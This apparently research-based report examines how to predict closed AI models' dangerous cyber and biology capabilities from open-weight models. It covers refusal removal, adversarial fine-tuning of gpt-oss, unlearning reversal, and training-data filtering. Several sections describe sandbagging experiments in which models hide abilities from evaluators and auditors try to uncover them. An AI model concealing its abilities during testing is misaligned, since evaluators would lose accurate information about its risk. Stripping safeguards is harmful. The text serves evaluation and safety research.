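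Three points is only a rough guide. A domain score can be based on as few as two benchmarks, so part of each deviation is noise. But the maths and software benchmarks also count towards the general ECI, which pulls it closer to the domain scores and makes the deviations look smaller. Cyber tests have almost no overlap with the general ECI, so deviations there could well be larger.

A model's score can also change between editions of the index, because Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive. By November, Astra's general score had changed to 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The switch to a Bayesian method probably explains only part of this change, since it moved stronger models' scores by only about one point on average. An evaluator should take the open-weight and closed models' scores from the same edition, because a three-point revision matters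 as much as the difference between Astra's general and domain scores.

### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

The best-known surprise in a dangerous domain is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so capable at hacking that, from 7 April 2026, it limited access to partner organisations, which would use the model to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several cyber benchmarks.

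In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI tried to settle the question by combining about fifteen benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI. Most of them measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. They include capture-the-flag challenges, where a model must break into a system to find hidden text, and simulated networks that it must take over step by step. Only one benchmark is explicitly about defence.

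For the larger current version of the index, Epoch AI first fits the cyber benchmarks together with the ordinary ones to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and slope. It then holds these values fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. The scaling makes cyber scores rise at about the same overall pace as general ones, so the index can show a sudden jump by one model, but it can't show whether cyber skills are growing faster than general capability over the years.

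Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Much of the difference came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a set of smart contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain).

The sceptics raised a valid point about the earlier comparisons. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that partners received in April. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also so close to the maximum that they could no longer separate strong models.

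The data behind the 7-month figure has weaknesses. Some scores come from the developers' own tests, and the 100% score on the smart contracts comes from a remark by Anthropic that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. The number of attempts also varies, from one on most benchmarks to 16 on OpenAI's simulated networks. These problems make the size of the jump uncertain, but it is hard to doubt that the jump happened, since AISI also saw it in its own tests.

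The jump was clearest in exploit development. The evidence is mixed for finding unknown flaws, which is a separate skill. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In the heavily audited code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A line fitted to exploit scores would be a poor guide to how well models find unknown flaws, even though both skills are called cyber capability.

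### Ahead of the calendar or ahead of general capability

A trend over time predicts a model's score from its release date alone, while a calibration line uses the model's general capability. Calibration can therefore account for a model that is unexpectedly good at everything.

Claude Fable 5.2 is such a model. When it came out on 9 November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues gave it a general ECI of 174. The trend that Epoch AI had fitted to leading models up to June gave about 168 for that date, with an upper bound just below 174. Fable 5.2 therefore reached its score about five months ahead of the trend. A forecast of its exploit score based on its release date would probably have been too low, while a calibration line would have accounted for the faster progress by starting from its ECI of 174.

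Epoch's September table has no general ECI for Mythos Preview, so it can't show directly whether the model was better at everything or mainly at hacking. Its successor, Mythos 5, provides indirect evidence. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, and its *System Card* (2026) describes the models in this class as one model in two forms, with different safeguards. Fable 5's general ECI of 162.5 can therefore stand in for that of Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests.

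If Mythos Preview was no stronger in general than Fable 5, its general ECI was at most about 162.5. The trend was at 159.5 in early April and rises by nearly 1.2 points a month, so Mythos Preview would have been at most two and a half months ahead of the trend in general capability, compared with 7 months in cyber. The difference of four and a half months equals about five index points, more than Astra's four-point deviation in maths. On the invented line, a closed model with that deviation would score about 69% where the evaluator predicted 48%.

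So the central estimates suggest that Mythos Preview's cyber score was higher than both its general capability and the trend over time would predict. They don't prove this, because at the lower end of the interval the cyber lead is only 3 months, and general capability could explain nearly all of it. The 90% interval for Fable 5's general score, from 159.3 to 165.8, adds to the doubt.

GPT-5.5 allows a more direct comparison because it has its own general score. That score, 158.7, was about one month behind the general trend on the model's release date, while its cyber score was 3 months ahead of the cyber trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computing power to answer, was slightly over a month ahead of the general trend. GPT-5.5's cyber score therefore also looks high relative to its general capability, but part of the gap may come from comparing it with a general trend that includes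 Pro models.

Calibration would probably have underestimated the hacking ability of both models. One possible reason is that exploit development requires a lot of programming, and Claude models tend to be better at software engineering than their general capability suggests. An evaluator who added a software engineering score as a second predictor might have expected part of the Mythos Preview jump. Another possibility is that developers of both open and closed models began to train more heavily on security tasks in 2026. Newer open-weight models would then also score above the line fitted to older models, and the problem would be an outdated calibration set more than a difference between open and closed models.

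### A backtest from open-weight to closed models

These explanations lead to different predictions, so evaluators could compare them with a backtest, which applies a forecasting method to cases with known outcomes. They would fit the line on open-weight models only, use it to predict the results of closed models that already have good scores, and look at the errors.

Three published studies each test part of this approach, but none fits dangerous-capability scores on open-weight models alone and then predicts the scores of closed models. Ruan and colleagues predicted closed models' scores, but they used a mixed pool of open and closed models and ordinary agent tasks. Kearns used open models throughout. The transcript-judging method in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* also worked on six closed models, but only in coding.

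The first closed models to predict should fall within the capability range of the calibration set, so that extrapolation error doesn't affect the comparison. Predictions for stronger models can then show whether errors grow as models move further beyond that range. The gap is considerable in cyber, where the best open-weight model trails closed models by 6 to 7 months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

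The analysis should also account for release dates. An open-weight model often reaches a given index value months after a closed one did, and its developer may have had better security training data by then. Comparing models of similar age, or adding release date to the regression, would separate the effect of a later release from the effect of openness.

Evaluators can also leave out one developer at a time to test whether closed models from different developers share an offset from the line. Suppose closed models from OpenAI and Google score 0.5 log-odds above the line. The evaluator adds this offset to the predictions for Anthropic's models and checks whether they become more accurate. If they do, evaluators can apply the same correction to a new company's closed models. Otherwise, each developer needs its own correction, which requires trustworthy scores from its earlier models.

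Epoch fits all models together to compute its index, so closed models' results influence the index values of open-weight models and can leak into the fit. A strict backtest would estimate benchmark difficulties from open-weight models alone, then place the closed models on that scale. Ruan and colleagues took the same precaution by running every preparatory step only on the models in the fit.

The choice of test also matters, because scores near 0% or 100% are of little use for measuring how performance changes with general capability. On CyScenarioBench, which requires complete multi-stage attacks, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark both scored 0%. Their general ECI is about 153, and most open-weight models in Epoch's September table are no higher, so they would also score 0%, leaving no slope to estimate. ExploitBench has the opposite problem. Epoch AI still counted it as unsaturated in June 2026,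 but OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without its production safeguards, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym scores leave more room for improvement, at 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol, but the benchmark's true ceiling is uncertain. Some of its 898 vulnerabilities may not allow a full exploit, and Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score. The exact ceiling hardly affects the Cyber-ECI, but it affects a regression on log-odds. Astra's odds of success are 1.7 times Sol's on the raw scores and more than twice Sol's with a ceiling of 65%, which would make the fitted slope steeper.

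Another problem is that models may have been trained on old vulnerabilities, so OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities that date from June to August 2026. A backtest on older vulnerabilities could favour the models with the most recent training data.

Evaluators would judge the result by the average error, which estimates the offset, and by how many closed models' scores fall inside their prediction intervals. They should also compare the line's predictions with simpler forecasts, such as the trend over time or the score of the developer's previous model. If calibration is no more accurate than these, the elicitation work has added little.

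A test on only a few closed models would support limited conclusions. Even if the 90% intervals were correct, three or more of ten models would fall outside them by chance about 7% of the time, and more often if several came from one developer. Evaluators can publish their predictions before new models appear, as Ruan and colleagues did, and add each new model's results to the record.

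## Experiments on how much elicitation raises a score

A backtest needs open-weight scores that reflect what the models can do. Uneven elicitation is a particular problem because missing more ability in some models than in others changes the slope of the fitted line as well as its height. Refusal removal, fine-tuning, tools and repeated attempts can all raise a score, but experiments show that the gains vary widely between tests.

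### OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The most thorough published experiment used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

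The attacker's budget is large for modifying a model of this size, because it is on the same scale as the computing cost of the original training run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour.

The team made a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and two more with specialist training, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat whatever earns a reward. gpt-oss had already had a lot of this training, so the team expected gains in particular skills rather than a general improvement.

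For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to search the web while working through a question. The training material included public biology question sets, private sets that OpenAI had built with specialists, and lab protocols with errors inserted by OpenAI's closed model o3. The team added the protocols because gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding such errors.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
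|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about creating a biological threat | about 20% | above the baseline, up from 0% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 42% (median) | below |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

The increase on the long-form questions came largely from removing refusals, and this was the only one of the four tests on which the release version refused often. An evaluator couldn't have included the release version's score of zero in the regression, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, which leaves a smaller part for the specialist training. On the tacit-knowledge test, they also had several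 copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the score.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test and lower on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 with a browser. But nobody had fine-tuned R1, and the same fine-tuning might have erased this small lead.

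The gains in cyber were much smaller. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, including high-school and college ones, and tested it on professional ones. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it ended three points below o3. The team also tested the model on five simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, where every model scored 0% without help. The paper implies that hints led to some successes, but the model card reports none.

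The team then tried other ways to raise the cyber scores. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and they had it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four points.

### Why biology and cyber differed

gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so refusal removal had nothing to unlock. The browser didn't help much either. Even after training, the model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%.

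Most of the failures came from weaknesses in general agentic skills and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such skills, so it is unsurprising that a few hundred more challenges made little difference.

This result is mildly encouraging for calibration, because if general skill limits cyber scores, a general-capability index should predict them fairly well, and evaluators could skip the most expensive part of strong elicitation. But the evidence comes from one model and a small training set with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The cyber ranges were also too hard to register partial progress.

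The result may also be out of date. Open-weight models in late 2026 are much better agents than gpt-oss was. Once a model can manage its time and tools, its main obstacle may be a lack of specialist skill, and specialist training may then raise its score more. Evaluators would have to repeat the experiment on a recent model to find out.

### What repeated attempts add

OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. To estimate the effect of more attempts, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

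share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of a single attempt, k is the number of attempts and α accounts for how alike the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means that the model tends to fail in the same way each time, so further attempts add less. The earlier estimate of 367 attempts for a score of 75% came from this formula.

If a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts, twelve independent attempts would raise its score to 72%, a gain of 3.1 in log-odds. With an α of 0.5, twelve attempts would raise it to only 31%. That gain of 1.4 is still nearly three times the offset of 0.5 in the earlier worked example.

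An evaluator who gave open-weight models 12 attempts and a closed model one would therefore create a large false difference between them. Giving each model the same number of attempts removes most of this problem, but not all, because α can differ between models. Two models with the same single-attempt score may have very different scores after 12 attempts, so the comparison depends on how many attempts they get.

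The realistic number of attempts depends on the attack. Someone using their own computers to search open-source code for flaws can try hundreds of times, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert its defenders. A calibration set could include both single-attempt and many-attempt scores, as long as each fitted line uses only one kind.

### METR's review of the experiment

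OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its method before releasing gpt-oss. METR reviewed an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. It did not test gpt-oss itself. OpenAI asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It counts five of the urgent ones as implemented:

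- OpenAI rechecked ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance, and reran all models on a corrected version.
- It added training data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely, in the form of the protocols with inserted errors.
- It showed how scores changed with more computing at test time.
- It spelled out the attacker's assumed resources.
- It reported results that helped to separate refusals from lack of ability.

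The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. METR considers this only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them.

METR writes that OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations, although the figures in METR's table add up to 8. According to the table, OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of six on additional tests. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, of which it acted on 11. One of the urgent recommendations it rejected was to run all the evaluations with a stronger scaffold that generates several candidates and keeps the best. OpenAI had tried this in some of its experiments and expected little further gain. That may be right, but the rejection leaves some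 doubt about whether the scores are as close to the model's maximum as the paper suggests.

ProtocolQA deserved the attention because, as METR notes, it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A few more points on it could therefore have affected whether OpenAI rated a model as High, so a calibration line for ProtocolQA would have been useful.

The review was also limited as an independent check because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change. Anyone can download gpt-oss and try a similar experiment, but OpenAI has not released its training system, private data or fine-tuned versions.

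### Accuracy and compliance in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

A calibration curve needs many models, and OpenAI's experiment covers only one. The closest published equivalent is in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025). They removed refusals from models in two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights).

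The researchers measured accuracy and compliance separately. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge related to dangerous work but are harmless in themselves. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The main measure, "effective dangerous capability", is accuracy multiplied by compliance.

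The table gives the biology results for Llama 3. The "after" columns use the most compliant modified version of each model.

| Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 56% | 2% | 67% | 0.38 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 66% | 3% | 85% | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 74% | 0% | 98% | 0.73 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 82% | 18% | 99% | 0.81 |
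| 405 billion | 85% | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.68 |

Removing refusals hardly changed the models' accuracy but made them far more willing to answer, so the product of the two rose steeply. The difference in this product between the original and modified models, which Dombrowski and colleagues call the safety gap, generally grew with model size. It is a reasonable rough measure of how much more help a malicious user could get from a modified model.

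The product is a poor measure for calibration because it mixes ability with willingness. It more than doubles between the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, but about half of that increase (on a logarithmic scale) comes from higher compliance. It falls for the largest model, even though that model is the most accurate. The removal method that had worked best on the smaller models did not work well on this one, so its compliance stayed at 80%. A curve fitted to the product would suggest that dangerous capability declines at the top of the range.

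The original Qwen models are an even clearer example. The smallest complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests and the largest with 21%. Accuracy rose from 51% to 84%, but the product of compliance and accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.18. An evaluator who fitted a line to these products would conclude that more capable models are less dangerous, even though the product fell because the larger models refused more often.

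A model's willingness to answer depends on its developer's choices and can change with a little retraining, so there is no reason to expect it to track general capability. The calibration line should therefore use only accuracy measured with refusals removed. If a closed model's accuracy is 80% with refusals removed and its public version complies with 5% of requests, both numbers matter for judging risk, but the line can predict only the accuracy.

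Accuracy is easy to separate from refusals on a multiple-choice test. Dombrowski and colleagues counted whichever letter from A to D had the highest probability as the model's answer, even when the model would have refused. This method doesn't work on tests where the model has to write an exploit or plan an experiment, so evaluators have to remove the refusals first and then check that none remain.

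Refusal removal can also damage a model. An AI judge rated some modified versions' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original's, although multiple-choice accuracy had barely changed. Other versions kept their full quality. Evaluators should therefore retest each modified model on ordinary tasks that require written answers, or they may mistake the damage for a lack of dangerous capability.

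These results are not yet a usable calibration curve, even for accuracy alone, because the regression's logistic curve starts from zero, while guessing gives 25% on a test with four options. Correcting for guessing changes the range from 57–85% to 43–80%, which makes the rise in log-odds about 16% larger. Without this correction, the fitted slope would be too shallow.

The study also plots accuracy against parameter count, which is not the same as general capability. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored almost the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on biology (81% and 82%) but higher on cyber (61% and 57%). Using a general-capability index would avoid the unfairness of comparing models by size, but it would not remove differences like the one in cyber.

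### Whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities

None of these experiments shows how close the scores came to the models' true ability, because nobody knows what that is. Some researchers have avoided this problem by hiding an ability in a model, so that they know how well the model can perform and can check whether an elicitation method brings it back to that level.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of it. Recovering it on a multiple-choice knowledge test took a few hundred examples, probably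 because each answer contained little information.

The researchers did not fully recover the hidden performance in two cases. When the example solutions came from a weak model, performance improved but stayed below the hidden level, however many examples they used. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, performance stayed far below the hidden level even with good examples, probably because the model could not imitate them well.

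The problem with weak examples could affect open-weight and closed models differently. Evaluators testing an open-weight model can often get good solutions from a stronger closed model, provided it doesn't refuse. For a frontier model, there may be no stronger model to use, and human experts may be too slow or not good enough. Fine-tuning could then recover nearly all of the open-weight models' ability but leave part of a closed model's ability hidden, which would look like a negative offset. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because it only requires a way to recognise good answers. In the password experiments, it often recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the model had reasonable examples to start from.

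Later experiments made the hidden abilities harder to find. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built password-locked models and others that hide an ability with a technique called circuit breaking. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal removal helped recover hidden abilities in that earlier study but failed in its own experiment.

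Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. In the main game, which AISI ran with partners, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly when it could not train them, and two when it could. Prompting was especially misleading because some harmless models improved more from a new prompt than one of the sandbaggers did.

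Fine-tuning on one correct solution from the test, however, restored the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models. Refusal removal restored none of it, and most scores fell. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used refusal-removal data that was much closer to the test, so their successes may have come partly from practice on similar tasks. Evaluators therefore shouldn't rely on refusal removal to uncover abilities that a model hides by means other than refusing.

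Training on a different task raised the hacking score of only one of the two models. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training it on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks didn't improve its score on them. So evaluators need example solutions from the dangerous-capability test itself, or from something very close to it. Such solutions take effort to produce for long agentic tasks. The second team ran out of time to produce them during the game, and the researchers trained Oak on its hacking test only afterwards.

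*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can permanently remove an ability from a model. The study applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 70% on the biology part of WMDP. Unlearning reduced the score to between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The best prompts raised it to at most 39%. Modifying the models raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods, and fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps.

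The lowest of those seven results was 57%, still 13 points below the original score. It is unclear whether the missing knowledge was gone or longer training would have restored it. The model treated with the eighth method stayed at 36%, but it had also lost most of its ability to write coherent answers, so there may have been little left to recover.

The difference between 39% and 71% matters for comparisons with closed models, which outsiders can usually only prompt. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of 65 versions of the Llama model. If a closed model's developer has used unlearning, outsiders may record a score near the guessing level, even though much of the knowledge is still there and fine-tuning could restore it. A line fitted to fine-tuned open-weight models would correctly predict a higher score, and the gap would look like a large difference in ability when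 it was caused by the evaluator's limited access.

These results probably make fine-tuning look better than it is. Taylor and colleagues warn that ability researchers have hidden with a password may be easier to recover than ability a model hides without researchers training it to. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and Che and colleagues also used only one. The experiments also don't test ordinary under-elicitation, such as from a poor scaffold, which fine-tuning may not fix.

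### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning can also push a score too high. Giving Oak the password raised its score by 13 percentage points, the amount the researchers had hidden, but training it on one solution instead raised the score by about 35 points. The extra 22 points may reflect ability that even the password did not bring out, or the training may have taught the model something new.

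Models that were not hiding abilities also improved. Two gained 10 points on reasoning or science tests after training on a single example. Most models reached nearly 100% on noughts and crosses, but only because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating moves it had seen. The second team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

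Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the ability. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. The same reasoning can apply to training data. One solved challenge cannot teach much hacking skill, so if training on it greatly raises a model's score across many different challenges, the model probably already had the skill. Training on hundreds of challenges could teach a good deal.

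By this standard, most of the recovery after unlearning came from uncovering knowledge the models still had. For six of the eight unlearning methods, Che and colleagues raised the score by more than 25 points with a single training step, which is too little to teach a model that much biology. OpenAI's specialist training is harder to classify because OpenAI intended it to teach new skills as well as uncover existing ones, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

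The choice affects the prediction. Suppose specialist training taught every open-weight model in the earlier worked example enough to raise its score by 0.5 log-odds. The prediction for the closed model at 158 would rise from 48% to 61%. If the developer tested that model thoroughly but without specialist training, it would still score 48%. That is below the new prediction interval, so the evaluator would wrongly suspect that the developer's test was weak.

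To check a developer's score, the calibration set should mainly measure ability that the models already have. Evaluators should therefore remove refusals, provide good tools and use a small, fixed number of example solutions. Each model should get the same number of attempts and the same token budget, and the scored tasks should be different from the examples. Evaluators can use a separate set of tasks to decide when to stop training, which avoids the exaggeration in the sandbagging experiment.

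Giving the open-weight models specialist training could still make the comparison fairer, because closed developers may already have trained their models on security tasks. But outsiders rarely know how much of this training a closed model has had, so they can't match it. Specialist training is more useful for a separate question, which is how dangerous a model could become if someone had its weights and a large budget. The sensible solution is to record two scores for each open-weight model, one before specialist training and one after, and fit a line to each set of scores. The distance between the lines would be an estimate of how much the training adds.

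### The state of the calibration set

No published study appears to apply equally strong elicitation to a broad set of recent open-weight models and then measure dangerous capability. Existing studies each do part of this.

| Study | Open-weight models | Elicitation | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss, with unmodified rivals | refusal removal, specialist training, tools, repeated attempts | biology and cyber skills |
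| Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | refusal removal | multiple-choice knowledge, compliance |
| Che and colleagues | 65 versions of one Llama model | prompts, fine-tuning and other modifications | multiple-choice biology |
| Taylor and colleagues | models with hidden abilities and harmless decoys | prompts, refusal removal, fine-tuning | mainly ordinary skills, some hacking |

In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues looked at the public documents of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found no sign that any of the three companies had tested its open-weight models with the refusals removed.

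*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing ways of modifying open-weight models, could make equal elicitation easier because it standardises the modifications and the tests that follow. But the measures it describes are refusals and general ability, so evaluators would have to add exploit or virology tests.

The same elicitation method may still raise some models' scores more than others. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on four open-weight models that were instructed to underperform. Switching off a small share of each model's internal components recovered some of the suppressed performance in all four, but the amount varied. Evaluators would therefore need to tune the elicitation for each model while putting the same effort into each, for example the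 same working hours and computing budget.

Dombrowski and colleagues could remove refusals from all but the largest Llama model on their standard setup of eight H100 chips. The strongest open-weight models, which matter most for the prediction, are often the largest, so evaluators with limited hardware may elicit them least well. In the worked example, a shortfall of 0.3 log-odds in only the two strongest models would flatten the line and lower the prediction at 158 from 48% to about 37%. This drop of about 0.45 log-odds is larger than the shortfall because extrapolation magnifies the error.

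Ruan and colleagues found that about a dozen well-chosen models could be enough for ordinary benchmarks. Giving that many models specialist training, at a seven-figure budget each, would cost at least $12 million. Refusal removal and a few example solutions cost far less, and the hidden-ability experiments suggest that they often recover most of what a model can do. Evaluators could use these cheaper methods on all twelve models and also give two or three of them, including the strongest, specialist training. If specialist training raises each of their scores by about the same amount, evaluators can add that amount to the other models' scores. If it adds more to the stronger models, the slope after specialist training will be steeper, and evaluators will need to train more of the set to estimate it.

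## What filtered and distilled training data do to the relation

Elicitation can only bring out or build on what a model learned in training. If one developer removes dangerous material from the training data and another doesn't, their models could have the same general capability and still differ on a dangerous-capability test, however well evaluators elicit both. This difference would be part of the true offset in the regression.

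### Matched models with and without hazardous biology

The cleanest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), AISI and the University of Oxford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, varying only the training text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

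Both filters used a list of about 6,000 technical terms typical of papers on biology that could help someone build a weapon. The strong filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a final stage of higher-quality text. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents, and only 5% were dropped.

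O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that Dombrowski and colleagues also used. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, and three language models that saw only the answers all picked the right one for nearly a third of the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used the other 868 questions, plus a second version of the test in which a model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

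| Training text | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both versions of the test. The filters removed 40 to 50% of the score above that level on the multiple-choice version and nearly all of it on the other, while general performance changed by less than two points. So two models with equal general capability can differ in hazardous knowledge because of their training data alone.

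After a correction for guessing, the weak filter's effect on the multiple-choice version is 0.84 in log-odds. On the invented line from the worked example, that equals almost five index points. The other version gives no usable figure because the filtered models' scores are too close to chance.

The filters might have lowered the scores simply by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

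The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on the scientific papers from which the test questions came. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog summary of the work, reports that every model's score rose but the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. In the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues, 16 or fewer steps restored most of the lost score. Unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge, whereas the filtered models had never learned much of it.

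Strong elicitation doesn't cancel the effect of thoroughly filtering the training data. An evaluator who fine-tunes a filtered open-weight model on a few example solutions will still get a low score, and that score will be accurate.

Tools can make up for some of the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. A filtered model scored close to guessing without the summaries, but when the relevant summary was in the prompt, it did almost as well as the unfiltered model. A web browser can also supply missing information that is easy to find, so the offset from filtering should be smaller on tests that allow browsing.

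These small models had not been trained to follow instructions and scored only about 45% on a standard test of general knowledge. Evaluators would calibrate on far stronger models, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### How the effect varies with the filter and with scale

In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*) trained pairs of models on data with and without harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, about a third of the way down to chance, with no significant loss on ordinary benchmarks. Corrected for guessing, the drop is 0.45 in log-odds, roughly half the effect of O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter.

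The Anthropic team also added a second classifier, the most accurate one on synthetic test documents. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered model. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore a poor guide to how much dangerous knowledge its model contains.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute about 30-fold, while removing only the medical words within documents was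 equivalent to cutting it more than 7,000-fold.

Both figures grew with the size of the model. If the same holds for dangerous capabilities in much larger models, filtering lowers the slope of the relation as well as its height. A correction estimated from weak models would then be too small for strong ones. But even the largest of these models was tiny by current standards, and the scaling result concerns how well models predict text rather than how well they perform a task.

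### Half the biology data, but no visible gap

OpenAI found no such effect when it compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini. For gpt-oss, it had filtered out hazardous biology data and cut several biology datasets to about half their usual weight, a reduction it did not make for o4-mini. The two models perform about equally well on general science and mathematics benchmarks, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to be better at biology. They trained both models on the same data to stop refusing, and found that gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with the trend.

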